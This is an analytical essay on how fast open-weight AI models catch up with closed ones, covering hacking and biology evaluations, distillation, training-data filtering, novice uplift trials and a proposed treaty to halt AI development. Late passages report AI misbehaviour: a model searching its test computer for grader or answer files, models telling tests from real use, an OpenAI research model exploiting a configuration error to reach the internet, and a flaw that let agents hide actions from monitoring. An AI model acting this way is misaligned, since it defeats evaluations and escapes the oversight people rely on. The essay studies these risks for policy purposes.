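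The lag seemed to grow in the autumn. Kimi K3 ranked third in July on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but fell to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the highest score of any Chinese model, 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. It cites new defences against distillation and tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia, which have reportedly delayed Z.ai's releases. The nine-month figure is a guess, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models somewhat. But if the guess is right, the short lags of mid-2026 depended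 partly on chips and model outputs that American companies and officials can restrict.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applied to it, an equally capable open-weight model would have arrived between August and November. AISI warned that its result did not predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved on earlier models by an unusually large amount. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 71.4%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7.

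AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the first serious candidate, in July, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to CAISI (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

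Those American models probably include some newer than Mythos Preview, which would make them too high a standard for this question. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. The two reports aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24% in the other, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of 25 points.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole exercise in one of ten attempts. Less than four months after the first closed model finished the exercise, anyone could download a model that sometimes did the same.

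Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who can keep trying has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access. It calls the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests were possible.

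Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, found that it was the best open-weight model at hacking and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before its release was January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from late autumn would give April or May, so the figure doesn't settle the matter by itself.

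Open-weight models compared better with closed ones in a November test by A Security, an Israeli company. The company built websites with 14 hidden flaws each and set two open-weight and five closed models to find them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. The best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86% per run. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw out of 14. None of the closed models came from Anthropic. The open-weight models were adequate substitutes for the closed ones in this test, but finding planted flaws in a website is a much narrower job than taking over a corporate network.

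By late November, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview. The catch-up period implied by the lag was nearly over, and the one candidate that both governments had tested fell well short. A later model may match Mythos Preview without anyone having shown it. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be better at hacking than Kimi K3, and AISI's list of publications on 25 November contained no newer study of how far open-weight models lag in this area.

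A lag can be measured only once an open-weight model has caught up, so an average of past lags is biased. It leaves out the closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet, and these may take the longest to match. If Mythos Preview still has no open-weight equal in early 2027, its lag will be longer than any that AISI found for GLM-5.2.

### How much less computing a follower needs

The developers who catch up within half a year are large companies. How long a poorer developer takes depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

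The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers and others. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computation a model needed to predict text with a given accuracy. The requirement halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, the same rate the Meek Models paper assumes.

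The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 essay by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compared models by their scores on general indexes of ability instead of their accuracy at predicting text, and examined how little training compute later models needed to match a score that an earlier model had reached. At 60× per year, the compute needed halves about every two months.

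Suppose a closed model cost $100 million to train, and a follower matches it six months later. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the follower spends about $58 million. If it falls by a factor of 60, the follower spends about $13 million. Cheaper chips would reduce both sums a little. Even the lower sum is far more than a criminal group or a university department could afford, so a lag of four to seven months applies to followers with a great deal of money.

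The low estimate probably understates progress in dangerous skills such as hacking. It covers only text prediction, and developers have since found large gains in later stages of training, such as the reinforcement learning behind R1. The high estimate probably overstates progress, because a small new model may owe its score to distillation from a much larger one, whose cost the estimate leaves out. Costs might fall that fast for a follower with a stronger model to distill from, but probably not for one that has to start from nothing. Some developers also tune small models to do well on popular tests, which makes them look more capable than they are.

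### The price of using a model

Prices for using a model of a given ability have fallen even faster on some measures. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of several tests. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper from the MIT group behind the Meek Models argument, found a factor of only 5 to 10 a year. It measured the cost of running a whole test, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed about a factor of 3 to better algorithms.

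AISI's prices show how easily such comparisons can mislead. GLM-5.2 solved the shared tasks for about 40% of what Opus 4.6 had cost four months earlier. If prices kept falling at that pace, they would drop by a factor of 15 in a year. V4-Pro cost about 1/45 as much as Opus 4.5, which was five months older, and at that pace prices would drop by a factor of around 9,000 in a year. Neither figure is a trend, because each comes from comparing one company's advertised price with another's, and those prices include whatever profit each company wants to make.

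The saving also depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. When CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar overall ability, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. Much of the apparent saving over Opus 4.5 therefore comes from Opus being expensive. In A Security's experiment, V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures leave out several parts of the system, so a complete search would cost more.

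The difference between 28 cents and $12.50 hardly matters to an attacker who needs one answer, but price matters much more to one who wants to search thousands of websites for flaws or repeat an attack that usually fails. An attacker could buy 71 network runs with V4-Pro for $85, the price of a single run with Opus 4.5. The extra runs would help a lot if V4-Pro fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

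### What the lag leaves out

The lag doesn't show whether a particular person can get, run and use an open-weight model. Commey distinguishes access to the weights from effective use of them, and gives Kimi K3 as an example of a model that may take some users much longer to put to work. A group that can arrange chips, software and staff at the same time waits only for the slowest of them, but the delays add up if each step depends on the one before. For example, a group that needs six weeks to get chips and four weeks to set up the software waits six weeks if it can do both at once, and ten if it has to get the chips first.

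Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 has at least 64 AI chips. As few as eight of the newest chips can hold the model, but serving many users at a reasonable speed takes more. At the rate Hyperstack paid for H100s, 64 of them would cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year. Buying the chips would cost much more upfront. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's report describes Kimi K3 as open but impossible for most people who have it to run.

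Smaller models need less equipment but are further behind the best models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on one high-end gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Counting from the release of Mythos Preview, that estimate implies that a gaming computer would first be able to run an equally capable model between October 2026 and April 2027. The early end of that range now looks wrong, since not even a large open-weight model had been shown to match Mythos Preview by late November.

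An attacker doesn't need to own the chips. Renting 64 H100s for a day costs about $3,000, and hosting companies sell Kimi K3's answers by the token for far less. But a hosting company can record what its customers ask and close their accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. When a model is too big to run on its users' own computers, whoever owns the chips therefore keeps some control over its use, and that control weakens as smaller models catch up.

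## Experiments: what a copied or released model makes possible

Researchers have tested how an ability gets from one model to another and what a person can do with a model once they have it. Comparing two models' scores does not show either. The experiments usually replace the dangerous part with something harmless, such as competition mathematics instead of hacking, or a virus that causes no disease instead of a pathogen.

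### Copying ability from a model's answers

DeepSeek's paper on R1 contains one of the clearest comparisons of a teacher model with its students. DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked answers from R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The table gives the share of problems that R1 and three of the students solved.

| | R1 (teacher) | Student with 32 billion parameters | Student with 7 billion | Student with 1.5 billion |
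|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 72.6% | 55.5% | 28.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 62.1% | 49.1% | 33.8% |
| Programming problems | 65.9% | 57.2% | 37.6% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept about nine-tenths of its teacher's scores with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student did little better on the science questions than the 25% expected from guessing, so good examples could not make up for its size. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, but it solved only 47% of the mathematics problems. At that size, training on the teacher's answers worked much better than repeating the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher.

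Copying can also be very cheap. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, collected 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models and trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the same mathematics competition before the training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. But the $14 doesn't include the far larger cost of training the base model, which Alibaba had already paid. The base model had probably learned most of the mathematics it needed, and the 1,000 examples taught it to use that knowledge in longer reasoning.

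Student models do worse on tasks that their training examples don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA models on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. When the researchers instead trained the model on examples of that type of question, it scored 27%. The students imitated ChatGPT's style across tasks, but they gained its ability mostly on the types of task they were trained on. Today's students start from far better base models, so the shortfall may now be smaller.

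Distillation does not copy safeguards perfectly either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI trained one version of its open-weight model Beam for ability and another for safe behaviour, then combined them by distillation. Distillation lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 4.4% relative to the safety-trained version. Reflection AI was trying to preserve those refusals, whereas a follower who wants only a closed model's skills has little reason to copy them.

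Distillation may transfer less hacking ability than these scores suggest, because mathematics problems have short answers that a program can check, while an attack on a network may take dozens of steps that depend on what the attacker finds. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview at competition mathematics but scored about half as high at rewriting programs. We would expect this gap if copied ability faded on long, unfamiliar tasks, but a smaller training budget could also explain it.

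### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of released weights

People who have a model's weights can generally remove the safeguards that its developer added after the main training. Many open-weight models refuse so few dangerous requests that this is hardly necessary. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models 398 high-risk biology requests from a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77%, Beam 65% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61%. The other ten each refused at most 36%.

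A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter discarded the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. In a less strict version, a small language model reread the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

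O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Models can often guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question by comparing the options. When the researchers prevented this, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering did not seem to affect their general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles. The same training left the filtered models unchanged.

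This is a good result against a modest attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion on which the models had trained. A state could use thousands of times as much computing power, and the experiment doesn't show how much would overcome the resistance. Someone with enough computing power and the right documents can presumably teach a model anything a filter kept from it. The models were also weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half of the public questions correctly.

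Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little when the user can look up a passage, because the user could just read it. That is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a stack of technical papers that a novice would need the model to explain.

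Later work suggests that filtering gets more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models, which were still small by current standards, handled medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

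*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, calls filtering one of the most durable defences available. The guide adds that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of the text that teaches a model to find software flaws also teaches it to program.

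Filtering training data would also have to become common among developers. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data but put off filters tailored to individual harms until future models. On SecureBio's test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models. All 13 scored at least 48%, while the median expert scored under 31% on questions from their own field. An attacker can choose among these models, so one developer's filtering achieves little while equally knowledgeable models remain available.

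### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out before the release how dangerous an attacker could make the models. They trained private versions to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on security competitions.

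The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" either. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

The assessment came closer than an ordinary safety test to testing what an attacker would have, and few attackers could match OpenAI's staff and training software. The measured gaps were small, however. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models were within five points of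 OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang says OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks. OpenAI's own summary is milder, saying that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them.

OpenAI was judging its own product and kept the specially trained versions private, so outsiders can't check those results directly. The assessment also describes the worst case as of August 2025. The weights haven't changed since, but people can now combine them with better tools and methods, a problem Goemans and colleagues raised about all pre-release tests. Some models may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In one of its biology exercises, Beam searched the test computer for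 files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, but found nothing useful.

Comparing a new model with those already available shows how much danger its release adds, which can be little even when all the models are dangerous. In November 2026, Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" partly because comparable models were widely available. But if each release is allowed to exceed the highest-scoring existing model by 5% on some measure of danger, the level will be 63% higher after ten releases, even though no single increase looked important. Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

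### Novices in a laboratory

A model's knowledge matters only if it helps someone do something they could not otherwise have done. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of this, a randomised trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet.

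Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

| | Models and internet | Internet only |
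|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result. Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. People with models also successfully grew cells about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

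Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The trial was too small for its main result to count as evidence of safety. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and success rates were lower than the roughly 19% without models and 40% with them that Hong and colleagues had planned for. They calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

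The results also depend on how novices used the models. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave incorrect sequences and materials, mistakes a novice can't easily spot. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work to get advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it.

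The trial gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which made their task easier than an attacker's. But they could study only during the sessions and couldn't ask an expert, which made it harder. The results also don't show how people with some training would perform. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and they would be more likely than a novice to notice a wrong answer.

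The trial also does not show what the models of 2026 can do. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The review cites later research in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, although Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

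### Novices at a computer

Models from the same period helped much more with work that can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models also beat the experts, who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question.

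The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, and participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, the effect is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully.

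Models can now do some of this work without a person. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step biology tasks that require software tools, finds that leading models match or exceed human experts. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that in mid-2025 the physical work was a bigger obstacle for novices than the planning. However, the two studies of novices used different tasks, so 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable.

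Two newer trials, neither involving laboratory work, tested whether models help people plan an attack. The larger is reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, assigned 527 non-experts to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some planned with a search engine, some with an unreleased frontier model, and some with the search engine first, revising their plan with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

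The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both in plans people wrote from scratch with the model and in plans they revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least improvement. The standard makes false alarms unlikely, but it can exclude real effects. In the chemical scenario, for example, the model improved the non-scientific side of revised plans, but the result didn't count.

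Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested. The filters would not have protected a model with released weights.

The other trial compared two open-weight models. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one person, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

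Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial can't support this because it had no group working without a model for comparison. The median of zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because if many people try something harmful, the few who do unusually well matter most. One of the ten people with Kimi K3 did far better than the rest, and a group of ten is too small to tell whether that person was lucky, unusually able, or good at using the model.

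### AI agents that reproduce research

A follower who has the chips but lacks experienced staff might use AI agents to rebuild the methods that other developers know. The difficulty depends on what the agent starts with, and the easiest task is to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Princeton researchers, tests agents on this task with 90 papers. When it came out in 2024, the best agent succeeded at about 21% of the hardest tasks. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 95%, after the researchers corrected mistakes in the automatic grading.

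Rebuilding the work without the original code is much harder. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), agents had to rebuild the work in 20 machine-learning papers, and graders checked more than 8,000 requirements. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21% of them. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41% in 48 hours, against 27% for OpenAI's o1. The o1 agent was ahead in the first hours but then made little progress. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Zhao and colleagues used a series of tricks that volunteers had found to cut the training time of a small version of GPT-2 from 45 minutes to under three. They asked agents to reproduce the tricks one by one, and these agents also struggled, even with detailed hints.

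Agents have improved a great deal since these results. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published a harder test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that agents had become better at building experiments than at judging which ones were worth doing or what the results showed.

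A follower may not need much of that judgement, because the leader's announcements often reveal which ideas work. Agents cannot supply the chips, though. Cottier's estimates for models like GPT-3 imply that replacing all staff with free agents would have saved only about 6% of the total cost. But skilled people also waste less computing on failed runs, and by his figures the most skilled and best-equipped team could manage with a fifth of the computing budget. So if agents became as good as the best engineers, they could save a poor follower several times more in computing than in wages.

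## Policy analysis: could AI development still be halted?

Since a finished model is so hard to contain, a government has its best chance of stopping a dangerous capability before anyone trains a model that has it. Barnett asks whether governments that came to see the risk as unacceptable could still restrain developers at that stage, and what might remove that option.

He builds on a draft treaty that he wrote with three colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would forbid further steps towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

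### The proposed regime

The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It has five main parts:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored data centre.
- Governments track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive large numbers of them.
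- Researchers may not work on making general-purpose AI more capable, or on methods such as distributed training that would help people evade the other rules.
- Each country lets its rivals check that it is complying.

People could keep using existing models, but the cap on training is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have banned training either one. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model.

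The limit on chips supports the cap. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. They would pass the lower threshold in 18 days but need five years to reach the upper one.

### How the regime could fail

The rules on chips fail if enough chips stay outside the monitored data centres. The 216 chips in one order from the Lui smuggling case could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about four and a half months, and 22,000 untracked H100s could do it in 32 hours. Distributed training would let a group combine several small clusters. Training Covenant-72B over the internet already took about half as many operations as the cap allows.

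More efficient training causes a different problem, because the cap limits computation but the danger comes from ability. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as R1 would have fitted under the cap by the spring of 2026, about 15 months after R1 came out. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would also have to shrink threefold each year, reaching a single chip in two and a half years. Governments would then have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

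Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention might give governments little warning. Developers could also get around a cap on training by having models reason for longer when they are used, unless this takes so much computation that only the monitored data centres could supply it.

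Inspectors inside those data centres would have to tell permitted work from banned training. Barnett and colleagues think regular inspections are ready to use, but that monitoring through software or special hardware still lacks working prototypes. If states didn't trust the monitoring, they could unplug their chips and let rivals confirm that the chips were off, but they would lose the AI services that ran on them.

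Barnett describes 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and grades each by how easily they could undo it:

| Grade | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or longer reasoning, that make training limits less useful; the training of a dangerous model; the release of its weights; the release of a model that can keep itself running |
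| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Tricks that defeat the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of credible punishment |

Nearly everything in the top row is information, which people can copy and can't be made to forget. Chips are in the middle row because inspectors can still find and unplug them, although Barnett thinks very wide distribution might be irreversible in practice. Distributed training seems to be in the wrong row, since its methods are as public as any others. Perhaps he grades it lower because governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters.

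Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether it could drive dangerous AI research by itself. He concludes that governments should act early, starting with cheap steps such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

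This is sensible advice if the steps really are cheap, but the same ignorance makes it hard to show that the point has not already passed. The regime lets people keep using existing models because Barnett assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. His broad definition of that term includes models that could cause large-scale harm, models that could substantially help build one that does, and models that someone could modify to do either. If a widely copied open-weight model already meets this definition, a cap on training comes too late for that model, though it could still prevent worse ones.

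### Proving that a model is gone

If a developer trains a dangerous model anyway and then agrees to destroy it, it can delete the files but can't prove to a rival government that no copy survives. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads copies, because many groups of chips hold the weights at once and the developer saves partial versions along the way. Even a tamper-proof record of the whole run would not prove that every copy is gone, because someone could extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers the numbers inside a chip from physical signals such as its power use. The developer's own staff could do this more easily than an outside thief.

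Barnett therefore thinks governments should start monitoring a developer's inference as soon as it has trained such a model, and watch for attempts to move the weights. Even this may not be enough if someone copied the weights before the monitoring began. If the developer has shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they would then need proof that every member had deleted them.

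The limit on unmonitored chips would still offer some protection, since a copy is useless to someone who can't run it. Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster below the limit. For the largest models, this depends on the kind of chip. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, too little for Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file. But sixteen H200s have about 2.3 terabytes and count the same under the treaty, because they calculate at about the same speed. A limit on memory would close this gap until somebody compressed the model or trained a smaller, equally dangerous one.

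### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because better methods would keep making models more capable under any fixed cap. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and they point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough that governments could conceivably track them. Barnett and colleagues see no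 technical obstacle to such tracking, but think that defining the banned research precisely would take considerably more work.

However, the small number of researchers is less reassuring than it sounds, because a secret project might need very few of them. Meta's core team for its version of GPT-3 had only 11 people. Barnett is probably right that a government would struggle to recruit famous researchers secretly, but it could use people who already work in classified programmes, or train students whom nobody is tracking. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Even a state with no secret programme might be unable to convince its rivals of this if it kept them out of its military laboratories.

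AI agents that can do research would weaken the ban further, because tracking people would no longer reveal where the research was happening. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not yet replace human researchers. Agents need chips, so inspectors might still find large numbers of agents running in monitored data centres.

A research ban can't withdraw methods that are already public. If it worked, the cost of training a dangerous model would stay roughly the same, except for savings from cheaper chips. That could still be very valuable, because the cost would otherwise fall at least threefold every year.

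### When one developer stops

No government has tried such a regime, but several voluntary pauses in 2026 show what a company can achieve by stopping alone. In August, OpenAI said it had halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in its next model, Astra (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). The company began releasing Astra in early September.

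Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

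The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to stop training and when it was safe to resume.

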